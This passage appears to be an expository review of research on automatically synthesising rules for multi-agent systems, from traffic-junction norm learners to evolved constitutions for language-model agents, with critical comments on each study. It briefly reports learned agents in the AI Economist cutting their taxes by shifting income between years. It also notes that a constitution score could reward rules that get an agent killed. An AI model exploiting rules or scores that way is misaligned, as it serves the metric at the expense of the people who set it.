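A designer could instead tell the cars only which states to avoid, but Morales and colleagues saw two problems with this. Each car would have to work out for itself how to avoid a collision, which may be hard to compute. Cars might also choose incompatible solutions, for example if two drivers each expect the other to stop, and they may have no time to discuss it.

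### Generalising a norm and undoing it

Suppose three collisions have led IRON to create three norms for a driver with nothing ahead and nothing on the right:

- do not go if there is an ambulance on the left
- do not go if there is a police car on the left
- do not go if there is a fire engine on the left

If all three score well, IRON replaces them with a single norm that forbids going if there is an emergency vehicle on the left. The program must already contain the information that these are the three kinds of emergency vehicle.

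IRON marks the three specific norms as inactive and keeps them in a network that links each one to the general norm that replaced it. If the fire-engine norm later turns out to be unnecessary, perhaps because drivers who ignore it never collide, IRON withdraws the general norm and reactivates only the norms for ambulances and police cars.

This caution can make IRON miss useful general norms. IRON generalises only when it has created every specific norm that the general one would cover, and all of them have performed well. If no car ever collides with a fire engine, IRON never creates the third norm, so it never creates the general one. Drivers then have to remember two rules when one would be enough, and there is no rule for the first fire engine that needs to get through.

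### IRON at the junction

The test junction had two crossing roads on a 19 × 19 grid, with one lane in each direction. Three cars entered at every tick and took random routes. Each driver could see one cell to the left, one directly ahead and one to the right. This allowed 216 possible norms, and so more than 10⁶⁵ possible sets of norms.

Morales and colleagues ran 100 simulations in which drivers broke the norms 30% of the time. IRON settled on a set of norms in all of them, meaning that the set stayed the same for 10,000 ticks and prevented collisions among cars that obeyed it. In one typical run, the first collision occurred at tick 13 and IRON created its last norm at tick 3,215. It had tried only 16 norms, which it reduced by generalising to these four:

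| The driver must stop if | Effectiveness | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| a car on the left is heading right | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| a car on the left and a car ahead are both heading left | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| a car ahead and a car on the right are both heading right | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| the car ahead is going the same way | 0.83 | 0.33 |

The last norm is the one the 2011 program kept withdrawing and bringing back. Drivers who break it usually don't cause a conflict, so its necessity is low but still above the cutoff of 0.2. Morales and colleagues call such a norm preventive, because drivers should follow it just in case.

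The effectiveness scores are below 1 even though cars that obeyed the norms no longer collided, because IRON, like the 2011 program, lowers the score of every norm that applied before a collision.

The researchers also compared these four norms with traffic lights. Trips averaged 27 ticks under IRON's norms and 46 with the lights, and would average 19 without any stops. Neither arrangement allowed any collisions. But the lights gave green to only one of the four approaches at a time. Real lights often let opposite directions go together, so the comparison makes IRON look better than it would against a well-designed junction.

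In further tests, with 100 runs at each violation rate, IRON always settled when drivers broke norms up to half the time. It settled less often at higher rates, and never above 80%.

All these violations were random. Morales and colleagues suggest that violations by rational agents would guide IRON better. That may be true if drivers break a rule because they know it is pointless, but not if they break a useful rule only when it is safe.

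### SIMON: fewer and simpler norms

A successor called SIMON (Simple Minimal On-line Norm Synthesis) generalises sooner. In *Minimality and Simplicity in the On-line Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems* (2014), Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues gave it a tree of concepts in which, for example, ambulances and police cars are emergency vehicles, and emergency and private vehicles are both vehicles. When two norms perform well, SIMON replaces them with the narrowest norm that covers both. It can therefore produce a norm for all emergency vehicles from norms for ambulances and police cars, even if it has no evidence about fire engines.

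If the general norm then does badly with fire engines, SIMON has no fire-engine norm to switch off, so it creates one, records it as a failure, and goes back to the more specific norms that worked.

The *shallow* version of SIMON compares only the norms in force. The *deep* version also compares specific norms hidden inside general ones. Suppose two norms are in force, both for a driver with a police car ahead:

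- do not go if there is a fire engine on the left and a police car on the right
- do not go if there is any emergency vehicle on the left and a car on the right

The second norm includes the case of a fire engine on the left and a car on the right. That case differs from the first norm only in what is on the right, so deep SIMON can combine them into a new norm that prohibits going if there is a fire engine on the left and any vehicle on the right. The new norm also covers bicycles, which neither of the old ones mentioned.

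Morales and colleagues ran each program 200 times at the same kind of junction, again with 30% violations. The SIMON figures are for the deep version at its best setting. The first three rows are trimmed averages, and SIMON's are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| | IRON | Deep SIMON |
|---|---|---|
| Norms in the final set | 8.8 | 5.1 |
| Conditions in all those norms together | 18.3 | 7.2 |
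| Ticks needed to settle | 6,324 | 7,220 |
| Different final sets in 200 runs | 173 | 30 |

SIMON's norms were about as effective as IRON's and only slightly less necessary. SIMON was also much more consistent, reaching the same final set of norms in 141 of the 200 runs. A single run of IRON produces one of many possible sets, largely by chance.

Optimistic generalisation doesn't always keep the set of norms small, however. Shallow SIMON produced larger sets when it could generalise all three of a norm's conditions at once than when it could generalise only two. It made more generalisations that it had to undo, and each of these left behind specific norms that were hard to combine again.

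The figures also depend on how the test is run. The 2013 paper reports only about 20 different final sets in 100 runs of IRON, compared with 173 in 200 in the later test. One possible reason is that the later test treated a set as final after 4,000 unchanged ticks instead of 10,000, so it may have counted sets that IRON would have changed later.

### LION: more freedom for the drivers

A short list of norms can still be very restrictive. "Give way to every approaching car" is a single norm, but it makes drivers stop more often than "give way to cars from the left". In *Synthesising Liberal Normative Systems* (2015), Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues found this problem in SIMON's usual result. Its five norms required drivers to stop in 18 specific situations. One norm required them to give way to cars from the left and another to cars from the right, although either alone would have prevented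 the collisions between cars approaching from the side.

Their next program, LION (Liberal On-line Norm synthesis), therefore analyses how pairs of norms work together when two cars can see each other and a different norm applies to each.

- The norms are *substitutable* if the cars collide only when both drivers break their norms. One of the norms is then redundant.
- They are *complementary* if the cars collide unless both drivers obey. The community needs both norms.

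LION learns whether two norms are substitutable or complementary by comparing how often the cars avoid a collision when both drivers obey, when only the first obeys, and when only the second does. The norms are substitutable if the three rates are nearly the same, and complementary if the rate is clearly higher when both drivers obey than when only one does. LION needs at least 20 observations of each case.

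It then drops one norm from each substitutable pair. It keeps a norm that complements another, and otherwise drops the one it can remove with less damage to the generalisations it has made.

LION and SIMON each ran 200 times. In 96% of its runs, LION ended with a norm set that was strictly more liberal than SIMON's usual one, meaning that it restricted drivers in some of the same situations and no others. On average, LION's sets had 90% fewer pairs of substitutable norms and covered 21% fewer specific situations than SIMON's. They were slightly more effective and contained about as many norms, but those norms had more conditions, which made the sets 28% less simple. LION also took 28% longer to settle.

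Morales and colleagues measured freedom by counting the situations in which a driver must stop, without accounting for how often each one occurs. If the 21% that LION removed are rare, drivers gain little. The researchers did not report whether journeys became shorter.

LION depends on violations more than IRON does, because it needs encounters where one driver obeys and the other doesn't. If each driver breaks norms 30% of the time, the first driver obeys and the second doesn't in 21% of encounters, so LION needs about 95 encounters on average to collect 20 such cases. If drivers break norms only 1% of the time, it needs about 2,000. LION would therefore take much longer to detect a redundant norm in a very obedient community.

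### Norms that spread because they pay

IRON, SIMON and LION assume that drivers obey at a fixed rate, whatever the norm requires. *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, which Morales co-wrote, drops this assumption and borrows from evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies become more common and unsuccessful ones die out. In a community of agents, this happens when agents copy those who are doing well.

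The program again begins with a collision. It treats the situation just before as a game between the drivers and creates a norm for each way of restricting them. For a car on the left meeting a car on the right, there are four:

- never give way
- give way to the right
- give way to the left
- always give way

The program gives each norm to a quarter of the cars and records how well they do. A driver gets 0 for colliding, 0.7 for stopping safely and 1 for driving on safely.

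The paper works through a simpler case in which half the cars never give way and half give way to the right. A driver's position and the other driver's norm can combine in four equally likely ways.

| The driver's norm | On the left, other never gives way | On the left, other gives way to the right | On the right, other never gives way | On the right, other gives way to the right | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
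| Never give way | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Give way to the right | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |

Each result counts for a quarter, and the total is the norm's *fitness*. The average fitness of the two norms is 0.425. A norm's share of the population then changes according to

new share = old share + old share × (fitness − average fitness)

so the share of cars that give way to the right rises from 50% to about 59%, and the rest fall to 41%. The program repeats this until the shares stop changing.

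A norm is *evolutionarily stable* if, once nearly everyone follows it, nobody can do better by switching to another. (If switching makes no difference at first, the norm is still stable if it does better than the alternative against agents who have switched.) Of the four norms, only giving way to the right and giving way to the left are stable. If everyone gives way to the right, a driver on the left who stops gets 0.7 and would get 0 by driving on, while the driver on the right gets 1 and would get 0.7 by stopping. Neither gains by changing, and the same is true with the sides swapped. If nobody gives way, both drivers get 0, and either could get 0.7 by stopping. If everybody gives way, both get 0.7, and either could get 1 by going.

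The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of a junction on a 7 × 7 grid. The program found 64 different games. In games where one of two cars had to stop, the population settled on giving way to the right 49% of the time and to the left 51% of the time. Where both cars had to stop, for example because of a wreck ahead, the population always settled on stopping.

The results were worse when a driver followed another car that might stop. According to the paper's text, drivers settled on keeping a safe distance 90% of the time and taking the risk 10%. A table in the paper reverses these figures, but the text fits better with the other results. Driving on usually works here and earns more than stopping, so a risky norm can also be stable.

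To test stability, the researchers started 100 simulations in which every driver followed one of the resulting norm sets, and kept adding drivers who followed random alternatives. The original set sometimes lost followers for a few rounds, but it won in every simulation.

### When drivers care too little or too much

A stable norm is one that agents will keep to, but it may not serve the system objective. The researchers showed this by varying the reward for stopping safely and running 1,000 simulations for each value.

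| Reward for stopping safely | What the drivers settled on | Collisions avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never giving way | 0% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | a mixture of safe and risky norms | up to 80% |
| 0.7 or 0.8 | mostly safe norms | up to 93% |
| 1 | always giving way | 100% |

In the first row, drivers consider stopping as bad as crashing, and no norm that requires them to stop can survive. In the last row, they are as willing to stop as to drive, so they all stop and never move again. A designer who looked only at collisions would choose this last population as the best.

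The method can't achieve a goal that the agents don't share, so the paper suggests adding sanctions. For example, a fine for driving on would lower the reward for it and could make a safer norm stable. Designers may find the method more useful for predicting which rules a population will follow than for finding good ones.

### Complaints instead of collisions

What counts as a conflict may be less obvious outside traffic. Morales, Mendizabal and colleagues, in *Using IRON to Build Frictionless On-line Communities*, let users decide this through their complaints. The simulated users post in a news section, a forum and a multimedia section, view each other's posts, and complain about some of them. Each post is either acceptable or belongs to one of four problem categories: spam, pornography, insults and violent content.

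IRON treats a post as a conflict if enough people have seen it and the share who complained exceeds a threshold. For example, 70 complaints from 200 views would exceed a threshold of 30%. IRON then creates a norm such as "user 1 may not post spam in the multimedia section". Morales and colleagues report that IRON produced norms when the population as a whole complained enough.

IRON can't measure a norm's effectiveness in this setting, because if user 1 posts no spam, there is no way to tell whether the user is obeying the norm or never meant to post any. It can measure only the norm's necessity, by checking whether people complain when someone breaks it.

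The simulation also makes complaints more reliable than they are in real communities. Every post has a correct label, every complaint names the right category, and nobody complains about an acceptable post. In a real community, a group could silence someone it disliked by complaining about everything that person wrote, and IRON would treat these complaints as conflicts. A minority might also find a post seriously harmful but be too small for its complaints to reach the threshold.

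### Letting agents ask for a change

In all these methods, agents influence the rules only indirectly, by colliding, copying or complaining. Andreasa Morris-Martin, Marina De Vos and Julian Padget argue in *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* that agents should be able to help write the rules. In their proposal, *agent-directed synthesis*, an agent can request a new norm or a change to an existing one. Agents called synthesisers draft it and must agree among themselves to go ahead with it. An "oracle" must then approve it before it enters the normative system.

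A request can contain information that no collision would reveal. A driver who waits every morning at an empty junction could ask for an exception, but IRON would learn that the rule is unnecessary there only if drivers broke it. Agents can also ask for rules that benefit themselves at others' expense. The synthesisers and the oracle are supposed to prevent this, which depends on how they judge requests. They would still need evidence about what a new norm would do, and simulation is one way to get it.

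### How much the small worlds can show

The experiments give good evidence that a program can find a short list of working rules without a model of how the agents decide. They give much weaker evidence about any real community, because the same researchers tested IRON, SIMON and LION on very similar junctions, with drivers who chose routes and broke norms at random.

The simulated authority also has information that a real one would lack. Its observations are always correct, it detects every collision, and it knows which agents obeyed which norm, though it doesn't need to see the whole junction at once. If cameras missed half the harmful violations and none of the harmless ones, a useful norm would look much less necessary than it was.

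Another assumption is that a conflict results from what the agents did one tick earlier. This is reasonable when two cars enter the same cell, but not when a lorry blocks a side street and causes a traffic jam twenty minutes later, because the cars caught in the jam did nothing wrong just before it formed. Morales and colleagues left the search for earlier causes to future work.

These methods date from the 2010s, and more recent research has improved on parts of them. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (2026) allows for chance, but it needs a formal model, which IRON does not need. Kong and colleagues' 2026 system can draft rules for workplaces, where a short grammar can't cover every possible norm. However, they tested only the drafting, while IRON scores what happens when agents obey or break a rule. A designer could have a language model draft the rules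 and a simulation test them, though the simulated agents would then have to understand rules written in ordinary language.

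## Searching for rules that score best in simulation

IRON and its successors create a norm after something has gone wrong. A designer with a simulator can instead define a score for outcomes, simulate the community under many candidate sets of rules, and keep the set that scores highest. Bou and colleagues found their best fines for typical populations of drivers this way.

Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, break the method into four steps. The designer describes the community's possible states, writes norms with adjustable parameters such as a tax rate or a fine, gives a formula for scoring outcomes, and chooses an algorithm to search for the best parameters. The search runs off-line. The designer doesn't have to define a conflict or trace it to the agents that caused it, because the score can describe the community as a whole.

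### A tax code for equality and another for fairness

The score is meant to capture a value, such as equality. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, define the alignment of a normative system N with a value v as

Algn(N, v) = E[fᵥ(out(p))]

where p is a random run of the community under N and out(p) is the state in which it ends. The function fᵥ rates that state from −1 (strongly opposes the value) to +1 (strongly promotes it), and E is the average over many runs. Only the final state counts, so hardship along the way costs nothing. The designer could average over every state instead.

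The example society has 200 agents with random wealth between 0 and 100. In each round, agents pay a share of their wealth into a common fund, which grows by 5% and then goes back to everyone. Ten agents always try to evade the tax. The norms contain 12 numbers: a tax rate and a share of the fund for each fifth of the population by wealth, the chance of catching an evader (at most 50%), and the fine.

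The scores for the two values are

equality = 1 − 2 × Gini index

fairness = 2 × (share of evaders who end up in the poorest fifth) − 1

where the Gini index is 0 if everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 if one agent has everything.

A genetic algorithm kept a population of 100 candidate tax codes and estimated each one's score from 500 simulated runs of ten rounds. For equality, the best code it found set tax rates of 20%, 29%, 26%, 35% and 27% for the five groups. Ignoring evasion, the first round would affect an average member of each group roughly as follows.

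| Group | Wealth before | Tax | Payment from the fund | Wealth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 10 | 2.0 | 15.2 | 23.2 |
| Second | 30 | 8.7 | 16.7 | 38.0 |
| Middle | 50 | 13.0 | 14.5 | 51.5 |
| Fourth | 70 | 24.5 | 19.8 | 65.3 |
| Richest | 90 | 24.3 | 9.9 | 75.6 |

The gap between the richest and poorest groups falls from 80 to about 52 in one round. After ten rounds the equality score is 0.95, which corresponds to a Gini index of 0.025.

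The code for fairness instead takes 72% from the fourth group and 66% from the richest, where evaders who escape detection end up. It gives the largest share of the fund to the middle group, which consists mostly of honest agents. The poorest group pays and receives almost nothing, so evaders who fall into it stay there.

Montes and Sierra then scored each code on the value it was not designed for. They also searched for two compromises, one that maximises the product of the two scores and one that maximises the lower score.

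| What the search maximised | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| The product of the two | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| The lower of the two | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Under the code for equality, only about 36% of evaders end up in the poorest fifth, and in the run the paper plots, most evaders become the richest members of society. The code for fairness makes many honest agents poor. Neither result means the search failed, because the score it maximised didn't count these effects.

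A search can also set some numbers almost at random. Montes and Sierra measure how much each norm matters by its *Shapley value*, the average change in the score when that norm is added, taken over every possible order of adding the norms. The best code raises the equality score by 0.61, from 0.34 without any norms. The tax rates account for 0.50 of this increase and the fine for only 0.01. A much smaller fine would therefore probably have scored about as well as the 61% that the search selected, although evaders would pay much less.

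The codes may not be the best possible either. The search was set to stop once a candidate scored above 0.9, and the winners for equality and fairness both did.

A later paper, *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (2023), treats each value as a separate objective in the search instead of merging them into one score. It also allows different groups of agents to have different values.

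### Taxing agents who respond

The agents in this example don't react to the rules. Evaders always try to evade, everyone else always pays, and nobody works less when taxes rise. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier system from Salesforce whose agents do react.

The system uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, at two levels. At the inner level, four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses. Each agent learns to maximise its utility, which rises with its after-tax income and falls with the work it does. At the outer level, a planner learns to set tax rates that maximise social welfare, given how the agents behave. The tax revenue is shared equally. Agents can't refuse to pay, so the tax is in effect regimented.

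Training the agents and the tax planner at the same time is unstable, because whenever one changes its behaviour, the best response for the other changes too. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the agents first, phasing in a penalty for working and then taxes. The tax rates were initially random so that the agents would learn to respond to many different rates. The planner started optimising the rates only after this stage.

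In a simple economy where each agent makes a single decision, the planner found nearly the same tax rates as a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. In the building economy with four agents, it outperformed the formula by 8% on a utilitarian measure of welfare and by 12% on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

The formula fell short because it assumes that one agent's response doesn't affect the others. When the tax on high incomes rose, the best builder bought less wood and stone, so the agents who sold those materials earned less, even though their own incomes never reached that tax bracket.

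High earners also learned to lower their taxes by moving income between years. On average, the planner in the four-agent economy taxed income between 39 and 160 coins most heavily and income just above 160 much less. If the rate were 50% between 40 and 160 coins and 10% everywhere else, an agent who earned 160 coins in each of two years would pay 128 in total, while one who earned all 320 in one year would pay 80. The researchers did not see this strategy under a schedule modelled on US federal income tax, where rates rise with income. The planner's schedule still scored highest, even though it made this tax avoidance possible.

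Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready for use as real policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of tax schedules depends on how welfare is measured, and could change if people respond in ways the simulation leaves out, such as moving abroad. *TaxAgent* (2025) has a language model design the taxes, but it too tests them on simulated households. Other researchers have tested machine-learned mechanisms on people.

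### Evolving a constitution

*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite the rules in a constitution for language-model agents, producing variants for the search. The rules are sentences, which are harder for a genetic algorithm to combine and mutate than the numbers in a tax code.

Six agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, share a 6 × 6 grid for 40 turns. Three need 150 units of wood to build a shelter, and the other three need 120 units of stone and 30 gems to build a market. Each agent sees only the squares around it and can take one action per turn: move, gather, deposit, give, send a message, rest, steal, or attack another agent. An attack kills its target a quarter of the time. Every ten turns, an "Overseer" removes the agent that has deposited the least.

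The score for a run is

S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C)

where P is the average completion of the two projects, V is the share of agents alive at the end, and C is the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten, up to a maximum of 1.

The search starts from a hostile constitution that tells agents to sabotage opponents, hoard resources and look after themselves. The same model that plays the agents receives a constitution with its score, productivity and conflict rate, and writes an improved version. The program then tests the new version in two simulated runs. Three populations of ten constitutions develop side by side, and every five iterations the best fifth of each population spreads to the next. After 30 iterations, the program keeps the highest-scoring constitution.

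Kumar and colleagues compared the winning constitution with three others: the hostile one, a short one with the instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, and one written by Claude 4.5 Opus. Each row shows the average of ten runs.

| Constitution | Score S | Projects completed | Conflict | Actions spent on messages and gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0.000 | 26% | 100% | 10.2% |
| Helpful, harmless, honest | 0.249 | 30% | 0% | 62.2% |
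| Written by Claude | 0.332 | 51% | 9% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0% | 0.9% |

The evolved constitution has seven rules. When several apply, the agent follows the one highest on the list.

1. If you are carrying something your team needs, deposit it immediately.
2. Keep your deposits above those of your lowest teammate.
3. If you are not carrying anything your team needs and are standing on some, gather it.
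4. Move towards the resource your team is shortest of.
5. Give any surplus to nearby teammates.
6. Broadcast your position only if you have found at least two units your team needs.
7. Do not attack or steal unless someone attacks you in the same turn.

### Why specific instructions won

The first rule is close to a conditional norm, with a condition (carrying something useful), a required action (depositing it) and a deadline (the same turn). An agent can follow it without having to interpret it, and a program could use the log to check whether agents complied.

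Under the rule "Be helpful", an agent must decide each turn whether gathering, sharing or reporting would help most. In one example from the paper, an agent carrying wood reasons that honesty means sharing information, so it uses its turn to announce that it is on its way to make a deposit. Under the evolved rules, an agent in the same position deposits the wood. The average delay between gathering and depositing fell from 3.2 turns to 1.1.

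Kumar and colleagues also argue that shared, specific rules make agents predictable, so that they can coordinate without talking. At least part of the gain has a simpler explanation, which is that a message uses up a turn and both well-meaning constitutions encouraged messages. The honesty rule included sharing the locations of resources, and Claude's second rule included broadcasting. In *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026), which compares evolved rules with rules that agents vote on, agents can talk and act in the same turn, so a message doesn't take the place of an action.

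The history of the search suggests that silence wasn't the main cause of the improvement.

| Iteration | Score S | Projects completed | Actions spent on messages and gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 2% | 7% |
| 1 | 0.104 | 9% | 44% |
| 11 | 0.254 | 31% | 33% |
| 18 | 0.517 | 83% | 25% |
| 23 | 0.577 | 95% | 0.4% |

Between iterations 11 and 18, project completion rose by 52 percentage points while messages and gifts fell by only eight. The paper links this rise to the rule about moving towards the scarcest resource. The rule about depositing first, which the paper emphasises most, appeared at iteration 23, when completion rose by another 12 points. But each row of results comes from two runs, and a rewrite can change several rules at once. Kumar and colleagues don't report removing one rule at a time from the final constitution, which would show what each contributes.

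The paper reports an ablation of the search that varies the number of populations. Three searches with a single population reached best scores of 0.364, 0.536 and 0.255, while two searches with three populations reached 0.577 and 0.530. The averages favour three populations, but the best single-population search beat one of the three-population searches. According to the paper's pseudocode, a search with three populations also tests three times as many constitutions per iteration, which could explain the difference by itself.

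### Was it a fair contest?

The paper states that Claude had full knowledge of the game and the objective. The prompt in its appendix describes the game but doesn't give the formula for S or say that finishing the projects matters most. It tells Claude there is no explicit winner and that projects may or may not be completed. It also limits Claude to six rules, one fewer than the evolved constitution has.

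Claude wrote one draft and received no feedback. The search used about 180 simulations, and its prompt to the rewriting model included questions about whether the rules were specific enough and whether agents were wasting turns. Specific rules and fewer wasted turns are two of the paper's main findings, so these questions were strong hints. The experiment shows that many drafts with feedback beat one draft without it. Testing whether evolution beats Claude would require giving Claude the formula, the same hints and the same number of attempts.

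### What the score of 0.556 means

The Overseer removes four of the six agents regardless of the rules, so V can never exceed one third. Rules can lower survival further by encouraging agents to kill each other. The second evolved rule, which requires every agent to stay ahead of its lowest teammate, can only change which agents are removed.

In a peaceful society, survival therefore adds a constant 0.1 to the score, so S = 0.5P + 0.1. A constitution that required every agent to rest for 40 turns would score 0.1. The evolved rules score 123% higher than the helpful, harmless and honest ones, but this percentage has little meaning because it depends on the constant. Without the constant, the difference would be about 206%.

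Two of the ten runs reported for the evolved constitution come from the search that selected it. This biases the average upward, because a search that keeps the highest scorer tends to pick constitutions whose two test runs scored high by luck. The bias is small here. If those two runs averaged 0.577, the other eight must have averaged about 0.551 for the overall average to be 0.556, which is still far above Claude's 0.332. However, the reported figures are slightly inconsistent, because two runs that average 0.577 must include at least one of 0.577 or more, yet the highest of the ten runs is given as 0.570.

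The description of the game has a bigger discrepancy. According to the appendix, agents gather one unit per turn. With six agents for the first ten turns, five for the next ten, and then four and three for ten turns each, the agents have 180 turns between them. Even if they did nothing but gather, they could collect only 180 of the 300 units the projects need, but the reported completion is 91%. Either agents gathered more at a time than the paper reports, or it measured completion some other way.

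For a related reason, it is uncertain why the rules succeed. According to Claude's prompt, an agent can carry one resource at a time, but according to the appendix, carrying capacity is unlimited. With a limit of one, depositing immediately is obviously right. If there is no limit and a single deposit can hand over everything an agent holds, gathering five units before depositing them would take six turns instead of ten, and the first evolved rule would waste turns.

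The ranking is probably still right, since the gaps between constitutions are large and the evolved rules gave similar results in every run, but these problems limit what can be concluded about other communities. One model plays all six agents and writes the rules, so the wording may suit that model better than others, and the agents may be able to predict one another partly because they are copies. The configuration lists a single random seed, so the runs may all have used the same map. Kumar and colleagues also didn't add agents that ignore the constitution, although the methods in earlier sections often depend on how many agents disobey.

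### Change the score and the winner changes

Kumar and colleagues checked whether their ranking depends on the weights in the score. In all 27 combinations they tried, the evolved constitution scored higher than the helpful, harmless and honest one, which scored higher than the hostile one. The first two have the same survival rate and no conflict, so the evolved constitution, which has higher productivity, was certain to score higher whenever productivity had any weight.

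The weights would matter more during the search, because they determine which trade-offs raise the score. Under the formula, an attack or theft lowers the score as much as losing 12 of the 300 units of resources, and the death of an agent who would otherwise have survived lowers it as much as losing 30. After the tenth attack or theft, further ones don't lower the score unless they reduce survival or production. A constitution that gained 50 units by having one such agent killed would therefore raise the score. No such constitution won, but only because peaceful gathering was more productive in this game. The stated reason for the evolved rule against attacking is to protect the score.

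Kumar and colleagues say that a society succeeds only if it completes both projects and each team has a survivor, but the score includes neither condition. None of the ten runs succeeded by that definition, since the best scored 0.570, which means 94% completion. A search that rewarded only full success might have ended with different rules, or might have made no progress at the start because every early candidate would have scored zero.

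*LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (De Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) reports an experiment in which the choice of score reverses the ranking. A language model designs messages to make 80 simulated agents cooperate. The rules are written by hand, not learned, and apply to the program that sends the messages. They ban appeals to fear, exaggerated or misleading claims, and very intense campaigns. The experiment compares three arrangements: no rules, the rules alone with the most intense campaign they permit, and the rules combined with penalties for manipulation and a reduction in how strongly messages affect the agents.

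The paper's preferred score multiplies cooperation by measures of autonomy, integrity and fairness. The middle column below shows this score without autonomy, calculated from the averages in the paper.

| Arrangement | Cooperation only | Cooperation × integrity × fairness | All four multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.645 |
| Rules alone | 0.802 | 0.764 | 0.733 |
| Rules, penalties and weaker messages | 0.770 | 0.752 | 0.741 |

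A different arrangement scores best in each column, although in the last two columns the two arrangements with rules differ by less than the variation within a run. The full system also has an advantage built into the score. The simulation calculates autonomy from how much the messages affect the agents, so an arrangement that weakens the messages gains autonomy by definition.

A designer can guard against a badly chosen score by rating the winning rules on other measures before adopting them. This takes only a few more simulated runs, and it is how Montes and Sierra discovered that their rules for equality made evaders rich. But the check can only reveal effects that the simulation includes. The agents in their tax example can't stop working, so the simulation can't show whether a 72% tax discourages anyone from earning.

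## Evidence from human groups and online communities

Kumar and colleagues tested their evolved constitution only on simulated agents. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had a program design a rule by trying it on simulated players, then asked real people to play under it and vote on it.

### Dividing a common fund

The game has four players and lasts ten rounds. In each round, one player gets 10 coins, and the other three each get the same amount, from 2 to 10 coins depending on the group. All four decide how many coins to pay into a common fund, and they keep the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the players.

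The researchers started with three standard rules. The *strict egalitarian* rule gives everyone an equal share. The *libertarian* rule gives players back what they paid in, plus 60%. The *liberal egalitarian* rule pays players in proportion to the fraction of their coins they paid in, so a poor player who gives 2 coins out of 2 gets twice as much as a rich player who gives 5 out of 10.

If the rich player gives 5 of their 10 coins and three poor players each give both of theirs, the fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

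| Rule | Rich player's share | Each poor player's share | Rich player's total | Rich player's total after giving nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9.4 | 12.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 10.0 |

Only the libertarian rule gives the rich player a reason to contribute. In an experiment with 756 people, the rich player's contributions fell over time under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian rule. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, poor players learned to contribute more but the rich player did not, which left less to share.

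Because training a program on live players would have been too slow and expensive, Koster and colleagues used about 4,000 records from pilot games to train neural networks that imitate people. Each network predicts how many coins a player will contribute next, given what everyone has contributed and received so far. These virtual players also vote, and they tend to prefer the rule that pays them more relative to the coins they started with. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to find the division of the fund that won the most virtual votes.

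The learned rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, except that players who contribute less than about half their coins get almost nothing back. The rule therefore enforces a norm of contributing at least about half of what you have, and the lost payment is the sanction. The rule is not itself a norm, because players can't disobey it.

New groups of people then played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, with the order varied between groups. They voted for the rule they wanted to use in a final set of games played for more money.

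| Rival | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on self-interested players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 62.4% |

The referees were 61 former players who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They responded less than the program did to what players contributed, and in particular gave poor players too little credit for generosity. They also had much less practice.

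The learned rule has a small margin over the liberal egalitarian rule. When the poor players had only 2 coins each, it got 47.4% of the votes when paired with that rule, which is not reliably different from a tie.

### Simulated players who behave like people

The fourth row of the table is the most informative for learning rules from simulations. Koster and colleagues trained a second version of the rule in the same way, but on virtual players that maximised their own earnings. With unequal endowments, this version paid out mainly to the three poor players, who held most of the votes. When real people played, the rich players soon stopped contributing, everyone earned less, and most people voted for the version trained on virtual players that imitated people. When all four players had the same endowment, the two versions were about equally popular.

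A rule can therefore fail among people because the simulated agents were too rational, even if the search for the rule worked perfectly. In this game, data on human behaviour corrected the problem.

Koster and colleagues also used the virtual players to run a tournament between many rules that blend the three standard ones. The liberal egalitarian rule won and, as this result suggested, was later the hardest of the three standard rules to beat in the human votes.

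This success may not extend far beyond the game. The networks had thousands of examples of people making the same kind of decision, with at most 11 options each time. Designers of a new community have no such records. The participants, recruited online in the UK and the US, played for less than half an hour and had no history with one another. They also learned how each rule worked by playing under it, and might have voted differently if they had only read a description of it.

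A program that maximises votes can favour a majority at the expense of a minority, so Koster and colleagues suggest changing the objective to protect minorities. Several of them later contributed to *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a wider review of such methods that also covers auctions and taxes.

### Simulating a community before it opens

Someone who starts an online forum has to write rules before it has any members to observe. For *Social Simulacra*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2022) interviewed 16 people who had designed or moderated online communities, and 13 found it hard to imagine how a new one might succeed or fail. Some recalled adding rules only after a disaster.

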